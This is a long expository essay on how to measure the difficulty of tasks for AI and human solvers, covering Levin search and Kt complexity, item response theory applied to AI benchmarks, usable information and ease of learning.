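| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2^10 = 1,024 | 30 |
| B | 12 | 2^25 = 33,554,432 | 37 |

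If there are no others, the Kolmogorov complexity is 12, from program B, and Kt is 30, from program A. B saves eight bits but needs 2^15 times as many steps. (Logical depth, a related measure, looks only at the running time of the shortest or nearly shortest programs.)

Suppose someone pads A with useless work until it takes a thousand times as many steps. Its total rises by about ten bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97), to 40, plus the length of any extra code. The task's Kt stays at 30 because the original A still solves it. If people had found only B and the padded version of A, they would estimate Kt at 37, seven bits too high.

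The minimum still includes padding if avoiding it takes too much code. If the only unpadded program were 45 bits long and took 2^10 steps, its total would be 55, and the padded 20-bit program would have the lower total, 40. The minimum also includes any padding the task requires. If success includes printing a million useless zeros, every successful program takes at least a million steps, so Kt is at least about 20.

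### Levin search

The logarithm comes from a search procedure that Levin published in 1973. The procedure works for any task whose solutions a program can check, without advice on how to solve the task. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), which goes back to a 1984 workshop, introduces such tasks with the example of symbolic integration. Finding a formula with a given derivative can be hard, but anyone can check a proposed formula by differentiating it.

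Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Stochastic Tasks*, describes the search in phases, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the basic version, phase i works like this:

1. Take every program whose length L is at most i bits.
2. Run each one for 2^(i−L) steps, including the time it takes to check the output.
3. If an output passes the check, stop. Otherwise go on to phase i + 1, which doubles the steps for each program and adds the programs that are one bit longer.

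In phase 30, program A gets 2^(30−20) = 1,024 steps, which is exactly enough. Program B gets 2^18 steps in the same phase and would not finish until phase 37. In general, a program of length L that needs t steps finishes in the first phase i for which 2^(i−L) ≥ t, or equivalently i ≥ L + log₂ t. The search therefore ends in the phase whose number is Kt, rounded up.

To work out what the phases cost, assume that no program is the beginning of another. The sum of 2^(−L) over all programs is then at most 1, because 2^(−L) is the probability of producing a given program by tossing a coin for each bit, and a series of tosses can produce at most one of them. Phase i therefore takes at most

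Σ 2^(i−L) = 2^i × Σ 2^(−L) ≤ 2^i

steps. Each earlier phase has half the limit of the next, so all phases up to i together take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps. With Kt = 30, that is about 2.1 billion, ignoring the work of switching between programs. If B were the only solution, the limit would be 128 times higher. The cost of the search is thus about 2^Kt, and Kt is roughly its logarithm.

### Conceptual jump size

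Solomonoff derived nearly the same quantity from a gambling problem. Every bet in a casino offers the same prize. Bet i costs dᵢ dollars and wins with probability pᵢ, and a gambler can place each bet only once. To spend as little as possible on average before winning, the gambler should place the bets in order of pᵢ/dᵢ, starting with the highest.

The rule also applies to time. Suppose one idea for solving a problem has a 10% chance of working and takes a minute to test, and another has a 50% chance and takes ten minutes. Starting with the first takes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 minutes on average. Starting with the second takes 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 minutes, even though it is five times as likely to work.

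Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* describes conceptual jump size, the ratio t/p for the idea that eventually works, as a measure for this kind of search. By Solomonoff's theorem, a search that tries all candidates with t/p below a limit, and doubles the limit after each failure, takes less than 2t/p in total. If p = 2^(−L), then log₂(t/p) = L + log₂ t, so the smallest conceptual jump size for a task is 2^Kt.

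In Kt, p comes from the length of a program on the reference machine, while in Solomonoff's system it is based on everything the solver already has to go on, such as rules of thumb and solved examples. An integral can therefore be a much larger jump for a beginner than for a mathematician. Solomonoff proves that if p is based on all the available information, except for running times that the solver can only find out by trying, the search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method. Levin did not make this assumption and proved only that the search time is within a constant factor of the best, and that factor can be very large.

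### The C-test

In the C-test, an early intelligence test built on Kt, people have to continue a series of letters. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives three examples:

| Kt | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first series moves three letters forward each time. The second alternates between two series. One goes backwards from a to z, y and x, and the other skips every other letter.

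In preliminary experiments, people solved fewer of the series with higher Kt, and their scores correlated with their results on an IQ test. This suggests that Kt can predict how hard people find at least one kind of puzzle. Letter series are a special case, though, because the program that generates a series is both a description of the task and its solution. In other tasks the two can differ. For example, an elaborate video game may have a simple winning strategy. Hernández-Orallo concludes that difficulty should depend on the complexity of the solution rather than that of the task.

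Similar ideas are still used to test AI. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposes an open-ended test of frontier models, based on the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference.

### From letter series to tasks in general

Hernández-Orallo's general definition covers only acceptable policies, those whose average result is at least 1 − ε for a chosen tolerance ε. The difficulty of a task μ is then

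min { L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ) : π is acceptable },

where L(π) is the length of policy π and S(π, μ) is the number of steps it takes per attempt on average. Memory does not appear separately, since using n bits of memory takes at least n steps.

Some tasks consist mostly of waiting. If the task is to press a button when a light comes on, a policy can check the light a million times a second or ten times a second. Hernández-Orallo's machine has an instruction, sleep(t), that stops all computation until time t, and sleeping adds no steps. Sleeping for a tenth of a second between checks, instead of checking a million times a second, cuts the number of checks by a factor of 100,000. This lowers the policy's total by up to about 17 bits, and it still reacts reasonably fast. Without such an instruction, the step count for waiting would depend on how finely the machine divides up time.

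The dot-panel task shows how steps and tolerance interact. In Hernández-Orallo's version, each panel has between 1 and 16 dots, with diameters that vary by up to a factor of five, so the darker panel doesn't always have more dots. For the policies that throw random points, the table compares their scores with the difficulty added by the extra points. The last column assumes that steps are proportional to the number of points and ignores the few bits needed to write that number into the program.

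| Points per panel | Average score | Extra bits compared with one point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.746 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 0.8495 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0.8675 | 6.6 |

Increasing the number of points from one to ten adds 3.3 bits and raises the score by 17 percentage points, while increasing it from 50 to 100 adds one bit and raises the score by less than two points. If difficulty counted only program length, throwing a billion points would rate almost as well as throwing ten, and a sampling policy could count as the best solution no matter how slow it was.

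Difficulty also depends on how many attempts a solver gets. Suppose the task is to recite a long text that is always the same, and the correct text appears after each attempt. The best policy for a single attempt has to contain the text in compressed form, but when there are many attempts, a much shorter policy can copy the text that appeared after the previous attempt.

If attempts were unlimited, one fairly short program could try every policy in turn and then keep using the best one forever. Its search would not affect the average over infinitely many attempts, so the length of the policy it found would no longer matter. Hernández-Orallo therefore fixes a finite number of attempts.

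#### The cost of verification

Levin search assumes that a single check settles whether a solution works. When luck plays a part, as with the random points, it takes repeated trials to tell a good policy from a bad one. Hernández-Orallo estimates the number of trials as

B = z²σ² / (r + ε − r*)²,

where r is the policy's average result, σ² is the variance of its results, r* is the best average any policy can reach, and z depends on the required confidence (1.96 for 95%). The expression in brackets is the margin by which the policy beats the standard. The difficulty of the task becomes the minimum of

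L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ) + log₂ B(π, μ).

Suppose the standard in the dot task is 80% and the required confidence is 95%. The policy with 50 points beats the standard by 4.95 percentage points, and the formula gives about 200 trials. With 100 points, the margin is 6.75 percentage points and about 97 trials are enough. Over all trials, the first policy throws about 10,000 points per panel and the second about 9,700. Easier verification thus almost exactly offsets the extra bit for throwing twice as many points.

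#### The difficulty of one instance

Hernández-Orallo defines the difficulty of a single instance by first finding the best policy for the whole task at each tolerance, starting from the loosest. The instance's difficulty is the total for the first of these policies that also handles the instance.

If a score of 50% is enough in the dot task, a policy can always choose the left panel, and it will be correct by luck on every pair with fewer dots on the left. At stricter tolerances, the best policy might sample a few points and solve pairs in which one panel is clearly darker. Pairs with a few large dots in one panel and many small ones in the other might require a policy that counts the dots.

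This definition measures how well an instance fits with the rest of its task, and Hernández-Orallo describes it as a notion of "rareness". An unusual instance can have a high difficulty even if it is simple in itself, because a general policy needs extra code for it. If none of the best policies handles an instance at any tolerance, its difficulty is undefined. Hernández-Orallo does not present the formula as definitive.

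### How much depends on the reference machine

The three C-test series differ in difficulty by at most five bits, far less than the length of a typical translator between two programming languages, so their order might change on another machine.

It is easy to build a machine that favours a particular task. For example, we can build a chess program into an ordinary universal machine U. The new machine plays chess if the first bit of a program is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program as U would. Chess now has a one-bit solution, and no other task needs a program more than one bit longer than it did on U.

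Kt has a further problem because the theorem covers length but not time. If one machine needs the square of the number of steps another needs, log₂ t doubles. Ignoring the translator, the total for program A rises from 30 to 40, and the total for B from 37 to 62. The change of machine can even reverse which of two tasks counts as harder. If the best program for one task has 25 bits and takes 2^10 steps on the faster machine, and the best for the other has 10 bits and takes 2^20 steps, their totals are 35 and 30 on that machine, but the same programs total 45 and 50 on the slower one. Kt is stable up to an additive constant only among machines that slow one another down by at most a constant factor.

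Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much a badly chosen reference machine can distort results in a related theory. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable environments and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Legg–Hutter intelligence is an agent's average reward across these environments, using the same weights. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which that policy is almost as intelligent as possible. The machine gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They also show that an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

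Leike and Hutter acknowledge that Kolmogorov complexity itself is less sensitive to the choice of reference machine than intelligence scores are. Adding ten bits to a 10,000-bit program barely changes its length but divides its weight, 2^(−length), by 1,024. Hernández-Orallo adds that the weights depend mostly on the shortest programs, for which the invariance theorem is least useful. Kt is a length plus a logarithm, so large differences in it are also more robust than intelligence scores. The estimated running time of a Levin search is not, because it is about 2^Kt, and adding ten bits to Kt multiplies it by 1,024.

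#### Replies to the objection

One reply is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define it by giving each machine a probability that depends on how easily other machines can simulate it, but no stable set of probabilities exists.

Another option is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. This would exclude the chess machine, because a translator from it to U must contain the chess program. It is less effective against machines that favour something simple. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the rigged machine can run the standard machine's programs with only ten extra bits if the agent must follow the favoured policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Their limit on the length of the translator in the other direction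 includes a description of the policy, but "do nothing" has a very short description. This option also still requires someone to choose the standard machine.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already objected to weighting tasks by the length of their descriptions. Hernández-Orallo's later reply is to build tests by choosing a range of difficulties and deciding directly how much each should count. The range excludes trivial tasks, whose difficulty is extremely low, and impossible tasks, whose difficulty is infinite. This limits the machine's influence on test scores, but the difficulties still depend on the machine.

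The most practical reply is to choose one reference machine by convention. Differences in difficulty are then well defined relative to that machine.

### Computing the minimum

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. To show that a program is the shortest that prints a string x, one must rule out every shorter program, but some of these may still be running, and there may be no way to tell whether they will ever print x.

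Kt is computable for strings. A program of length L that runs for t steps has a total of L + log₂ t, which is at most h only if the program finishes within 2^(h−L) steps. A search for programs with a total of at most h can therefore stop running each one at that limit. Hernández-Orallo counts this as an advantage of using Kt in the C-test. But for tasks with infinitely many instances, Kt is uncomputable in general, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it succeeds on all instances.

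Even when Kt is computable, finding it can take a lot of computation. Ruling out all programs with totals below h by running them takes up to about 2^h steps, which is roughly a billion for h = 30 and more than 10^30 for h = 100. Critics of the C-test pointed out that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program had required running over two trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo replies that test designers can do this work once, in advance, just as psychologists spend most of their effort finding good test questions.

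That is reasonable for letter puzzles, but hardly for translation or programming. For most tasks, the best known program gives evaluators only an upper bound on the minimum. The minimum does exist, even for the tasks in Blum's speedup theorem.

### Difficulty given a trained model

A language model changes how much a program has to contain. In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defined the complexity of a task T at performance δ as

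C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T.

This measure ignores running time. C(T_δ | θ) is the same minimum for programs that can use a model's weights θ (the numbers it learned in training), and the length of the weights isn't counted.

Their reference machine is a Python interpreter with all its libraries. A program's length is the size of its script plus any accompanying data or additional weights. The researchers acknowledge that someone could cheat by putting a whole solution into a library, but they did not do this. They looked for short programs using methods such as adding worked examples to the prompt, training the model on a small compressed dataset, and storing small adjustments to its weights.

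Three models with only general training on text correctly answered between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, less than a page of text, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the score of the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference version.

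The result also depends on the model's stage of training. After general training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After further training on instructions and solved problems, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. The further training included GSM8K's own training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

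C(T_δ | θ) is therefore a relation between a task and a model. To make it a property of the task alone, the program would have to include the model's weights. Olmo3-32B has about 32 billion weights, which take up about 5 × 10^11 bits at 16 bits each, over a hundred million times the length of the 4,358-bit program. A self-contained program might be much shorter than that, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues had no practical way to estimate the minimum length without a model. The invariance theorem allows a model to be added to the reference machine, but its additive constant can then be far larger than the quantity being measured.

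Including time would barely change these numbers, since even 10^15 steps add only 50 bits. But program length is useless here for estimating how much computation the search needs. A blind Levin search for a program of 4,358 bits might take around 2^4,358 steps, while the researchers needed far fewer because they started from examples of the task.

### How past data speeds up the search

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) derives how much past data can help a solver on tasks where a program can check any proposed answer. Trying all possible answers eventually produces a correct one if one exists, so past data can improve the solver's speed rather than its accuracy.

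Achille and Soatto first define the time a random process needs to solve a task. They divide the length of each successful run by its probability, and call the minimum over all successful runs "proper time". Suppose the task is to find an n-bit password by trying every possibility. A solver that guesses the first k bits has only 2^(n−k) possibilities left to try, but its guess is right with probability 2^(−k). The ratio is 2^n for every k, so guessing some of the bits doesn't reduce the proper time. Proper time has the same form as conceptual jump size, and it also applies to language models, which assign a probability to every piece of text they might generate while working on a problem.

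If h is a successful run, let ℓ(h) be −log₂ of its probability and ℓ(h | D) the same quantity after the solver has learned from data D. For a run of fixed length, the time needed to find it is proportional to 2^ℓ(h), so

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D).

Each bit of relevant information halves the search time, so a hint with ten useful bits makes the search about a thousand times faster. In the earlier example, data that shortened the description of program A from 20 bits to 10 would reduce its total from 30 to 20, although the program would still take 1,024 steps. One way to shorten descriptions is to give a short name to code that appears in many solutions, which makes every program that uses it easier to find.

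If past and future solutions are drawn independently from the same process q, past solutions can help with a new one only by providing information about q. The logarithm of the speed-up is therefore at most about K(q), the length of the shortest description of q. If q is simple, a solver can learn little from past solutions, however many it has. Achille and Soatto argue that human writing is different because the information that one stretch of text provides about the next appears to keep growing with length, roughly as a power of the number of words.

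From this assumption, they estimate that a solver needs about 100,000 training tokens for solutions of 10,000 tokens. They consider this realistic for adapting a model that can already use language, but a clear underestimate for training one from scratch. One reason is that the theory assumes a solver recognises and stores a useful fact the first time it appears, while real models usually have to see it several times.

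## Difficulty estimated from which solvers succeed

For most tasks nobody knows the shortest or fastest successful program, but anyone can give a task to many solvers and count how many succeed. A success rate of 30% can mean that the task is hard or that the solvers are weak. Psychologists developed item response theory for school and aptitude tests to estimate task difficulty and solver ability from the same results. An item is a single test question, or instance, and its difficulty is the ability at which a solver has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

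### The two-parameter model

The two-parameter model gives the chance that solver i succeeds at item j as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is the solver's ability (not a model's weights, as in the previous section), bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Discrimination determines how steeply the chance rises around that point, so an item with high discrimination separates solvers just below its difficulty from those just above it. The calculation becomes easier with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

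ln(P / (1 − P)) = aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ).

Suppose three solvers attempt each of three items many times. The table gives their success rates, with the rounded log-odds in brackets.

| Solver | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (0) | 27% (−1) | 5% (−3) |
| B | 73% (1) | 50% (0) | 27% (−1) |
| C | 88% (2) | 73% (1) | 73% (1) |

Fitting the model by hand starts with choosing item 1 as the reference and giving it a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The log-odds in its column then equal the solvers' abilities, which are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. For item 2, the log-odds also rise by 1 per unit of ability and reach zero at ability 1, so its discrimination and difficulty are both 1. For item 3, they rise by 2 per unit and reach zero halfway between B and C, so its discrimination is 2 and its difficulty is 1.5. Real results never fit the model this exactly, and most solvers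 answer each item only once, so software searches for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every predicted success rate the same, because abilities and difficulties enter the formula only as the difference θᵢ − bⱼ. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also leaves the predictions the same. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit. Item 3 can't be called one and a half times as difficult as item 2, because after the shift their difficulties are 11.5 and 11. But the gap between items 1 and 2 is twice the gap between items 2 and 3 on every version of the scale.

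### Rasch's claim and its condition

Around 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch argued that a comparison between two items can be independent of which people took the test. Rasch's model achieves this by giving all items the same discrimination, say 1. The odds of solving item j are then e^(θ − bⱼ). Consider only the solvers who get exactly one of items 1 and 2 right. If a solver's answers are independent of each other once ability is fixed, the chance of solving only item 1, divided by the chance of solving only item 2, is

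e^(θ − b₁) / e^(θ − b₂) = e^(b₂ − b₁).

The ability θ has cancelled out. With the difficulties from the table, about 366 of 1,000 solvers of ability 0 would solve only item 1, and about 134 would solve only item 2. Among 1,000 solvers of ability 2, the numbers would be about 237 and 87. The ratio is about 2.7, or e¹, in both groups, so both give the same difference in difficulty between the items.

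Item 3 doesn't meet the condition, because its discrimination is 2. Solver A does much worse on it than on item 2, while solver C does equally well on both. A solver of ability 3 would solve item 2 88% of the time and item 3 95% of the time. So even when the two-parameter model fits perfectly, which of two items is harder can depend on the solver.

Rasch's claim also requires a single ability to account for all the results. Suppose one item is a Latin sentence to translate and the other is a differential equation. Classicists succeed at the Latin 80% of the time and at the equation 20% of the time, and for engineers the rates are reversed. If higher ability always improves the chance of success, a single ability can't explain these results, because the abler group would have to do better on both items. In a sample that is three-quarters classicists, 65% translate the sentence and 35% solve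 the equation, so the equation appears harder. In a sample that is three-quarters engineers, 35% translate the sentence and 65% solve the equation, so the Latin appears harder.

### From single questions to whole benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI applies the model to whole benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions for AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

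score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is shallower when the questions vary more in difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models' estimated capabilities can be compared even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

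Someone still has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the published index. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because the index's zero is a matter of convention. The same is true of Celsius, which originally took its zero and degree from the freezing and boiling points of water, so 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with time horizons, which tie ability to human working time. The index can combine many more benchmarks, but its numbers are harder to interpret.

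#### Adding models and benchmarks

Adding a solver can change the estimated difficulties even if the other solvers' results stay the same. Suppose the new solver, D, has success rates of 88%, 27% and 73% on the three items. With item 1 as the reference, D's ability is 2, the same as C's, and D's result on item 3 fits the existing line. But D does far worse than C on item 2. The best-fitting straight line through the four log-odds for item 2 now has a slope of 0.45 and reaches zero at an ability of 1.8, so item 2, which was easier than item 3 before D was added, is now harder.

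Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, object to item response theory for AI mainly because its difficulty estimates depend on the population of solvers. Human populations change slowly, but the population of AI models changes every few months, so the estimates soon go out of date.

Ho and colleagues' estimates were fairly stable when they changed the data. Adding about 100 older scores lowered GPT-5's estimated capability from 2.65 to 2.61 and raised GPT-4's from 1.60 to 1.62. With all the benchmarks included, the estimated capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues refitted their statistical model 100 times with random selections of benchmarks, 95% of the refits gave a rate between 0.43 and 0.64.

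Difficulty estimates are least reliable for new benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 4 and the best model has a capability of 2.65. The model would score about 0.5% if the benchmark's difficulty were 4, and about 0.008% if it were 5. On a hundred questions, it would usually score zero in either case. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. The estimates become much more reliable once a few models score in the middle of the range.

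Another problem with using average scores is that a benchmark counts twice as much in the fit if someone splits it into two similar halves and enters them separately, even though no question has changed. Ho and colleagues would prefer to use results for individual questions, but these are not available for many benchmarks.

Some models, like the classicists and engineers, are better at different kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found that a second factor explains much of the variation in scores that general capability does not. Burnham called this factor "Claudiness", meaning strength at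 coding but weakness at vision and mathematics.

### Usable information

A measure of difficulty can specify the solvers in its definition rather than depend on whichever ones were sampled. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) measures how much an input helps a given family of models, V, to predict the right answer. The paper gives the example of encrypting the texts in a task where a model must tell whether each text is positive or negative. In Claude Shannon's theory, which ignores the work of decoding, the encrypted texts contain as much information about the answers as the originals. But a model that can't decrypt them can no longer use that information.

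Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average number of bits of surprise that a model in V can achieve when it predicts the answer Y without seeing the input. H_V(Y|X) is the same quantity when it does see the input X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The lower this number, the more difficult the dataset is for V. To estimate it, researchers train one model g′ on the ordinary examples and another model g on the same answers with blank inputs. For a single instance with input x and correct answer y, the pointwise version is

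PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

where g′[x](y) and g[∅](y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer.

In the SNLI dataset, for example, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If these three answers are equally common, the model with blank inputs gives each a probability of one third. An instance on which the other model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% has log₂ 0.9 − log₂ (1/3) ≈ 1.43 bits. At 10%, it has about −1.74 bits, because the input made the model less likely to choose the correct answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that predictions start to go wrong below about 0.5 bits on all three datasets they examined. With three equally common answers, 0.5 bits corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 47%.

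These values are affected by shortcuts and mistakes in the dataset. When Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words in SNLI, the average for contradictions fell only from 1.309 to 1.224 bits for BERT, an early language model from Google. Most of what makes the dataset easy for BERT therefore doesn't depend on word order. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, "Cynthia chewed." is one of the hardest instances, at about −3.5 bits. It is labeled ungrammatical, which Ethayarajh and colleagues think is a mistake.

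Usable information has a true zero, when the input does not improve the predictions of the model family V. But it depends on the choice of V as much as program length depends on the reference machine. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon mutual information, and encrypting the input no longer makes a task more difficult.

### Scoring the task before the solver

Zhou and colleagues rate the demands of a task before any solver attempts it. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the instance is and how much time it takes. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 20 benchmarks. On samples that people had also rated, its agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count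 as good.

Next, Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on each scale. They take the instances on which no other demand is higher and fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The ability is roughly the level at which this curve passes 50%. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in the natural sciences is 4.3. In a 2025 version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues use this case to show how ability differs from accuracy. The model answered 62% of the relevant instances correctly. Repeating each level-5 instance 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would stay the same because its success rate at each level would not change. A model's ability also does not depend on other models' results.

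The scales can explain why a model scores very differently on benchmarks that supposedly test the same thing. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on the school problems in GSM8K but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, though both test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability is 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem demands level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard problems typically demand around level 4 and sometimes 5.

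Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 language models to predict whether the model will succeed on an instance. The program uses the instance's 18 demand levels and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers measured its accuracy as the probability that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, as does using the model's average score for every instance. The programs averaged 0.84 on held-out instances from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

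A Llama model trained to predict success directly from the question text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and lost much more than the demand-based program on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each language model, compared with four seconds on a laptop processor for the demand-based program. Standard item response models can't predict success on a new item, because they can't estimate its difficulty until some solvers have tried it.

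These scales are still defined partly in terms of people, though they don't depend on a population of AI models. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can do a task at level l, which means one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated the levels against actual human success rates. They intend ratios between levels to be meaningful, so that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. By the rule of thumb, however, only a hundredth as many people can do a level 4 task, so "twice" depends on the choice of a logarithmic scale.

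### How far solvers agree on what is hard

The choice of solvers matters little when they all find the same items hard, which is nearly true of similar language models on some datasets. Ethayarajh and colleagues found correlations above 0.80 between four small models' pointwise values for SNLI. Retraining one of the models from different random starting points gave correlations above 0.85, so changing the model mattered only slightly more than changing the starting point. On CoLA, where BERT can use much less information, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65.

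Agreement between models also depends on what an instance demands. Zhou and colleagues found that success falls in much the same way for all 15 models as demands on attention rise. As demands on knowledge of the social sciences rise, success falls more gradually, and the pattern differs a lot between models.

People and language models also partly agree on difficulty. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The more tokens a model wrote on a problem, the longer people tended to spend on it. This held both between problems within a task and between tasks.

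Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubt that the similarity means LLMs reason much like humans. They varied how much working gpt-oss-120b wrote, including none at all, on six of the seven tasks in the published study. Its accuracy barely changed on five of the six. They suggest that models learn to write more on hard problems because their training examples do, even where the extra text doesn't help.

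This is a serious objection to the idea that people and models reason alike. It matters less for ranking tasks, since token counts could indicate which problems are hard even if the tokens didn't help the model solve them. But Vankov and colleagues also found a case where the human and model rankings differ. People take longer to add two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, while gpt-oss-120b wrote about the same number of tokens for both.

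Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, also compared attempts at the same problem and found that reasoning models use more tokens when they get it wrong than when they get it right, whereas people spend less time on the attempts they get wrong. The length of a single attempt therefore reflects how that attempt went as well as the problem's difficulty. Averages over many attempts are better evidence of difficulty, but they can still differ between people and models that succeed at different rates.

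### Ease of learning

Another way to compare tasks is to see how readily solvers learn them. In *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, Pereyda and Holder (2020) trained neural networks of many sizes for the same length of time on five datasets and based their measure on how score varied with size. The most complex dataset by this measure was CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 kinds of object, and the simplest was Cartpole, in which the solver balances a pole on a moving cart. This order is plausible, but all the solvers were neural networks, and all five tasks were posed as image classification.

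Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, argue that ease of learning is a steadier measure than description length, because description length depends on which operations the language provides. With only OR and NOT, "A or B" takes one operator and "A and B" takes four, as NOT(NOT A OR NOT B). With only AND and NOT, the counts are reversed. Their example is the 65,536 ways to sort objects by four yes-or-no features. With nine operators, each can be described in at most eight symbols, but with only OR and NOT some need as many as 35.

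The evidence for ease of learning comes from quantifiers, such as "most" and "at least four". In most languages these are monotone. For example, if most people in Seattle like hiking, then most of them like going outdoors. Neural networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which is not monotone. A later experiment with many more quantifiers found that the more monotone ones are easier to learn, and the order was largely the same for two quite different architectures, LSTMs and Transformers. Monotonicity was also much more closely related to ease of learning than to description length. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose that all sufficiently general learners share one order of difficulty.

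The comparison is somewhat unfair to description length, because a formula limited to OR and NOT must write out every AND in full, while a program can define AND once and reuse it. The invariance theorem relies on this ability, but its constant can still change the ranking of descriptions only eight symbols long, so the criticism holds for simple concepts.

Ease of learning can also depend on how the task is written down. In decimal notation, the last digit shows whether a number is even, but checking whether it is divisible by three requires all the digits. In base three, the reverse is true. A network that reads digits should therefore learn evenness more easily in decimal and divisibility by three more easily in base three. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik criticise Kolmogorov complexity for depending on the encoding, but ease of learning has the same problem.

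Which of two tasks is harder can also depend on the learner. Suppose one task is to learn whether a string of 21 zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, and another is to learn whether most of its digits are ones. A program that solves linear equations modulo 2 can learn the odd-number rule from little more than 21 random examples, but it can't represent the majority rule at all. A single artificial neuron, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, can learn the majority rule but can't represent the odd-number rule. Neither is a general learner, so this example doesn't refute the proposal. But LSTMs and Transformers are both neural networks that learn by gradually adjusting their weights, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of learners.

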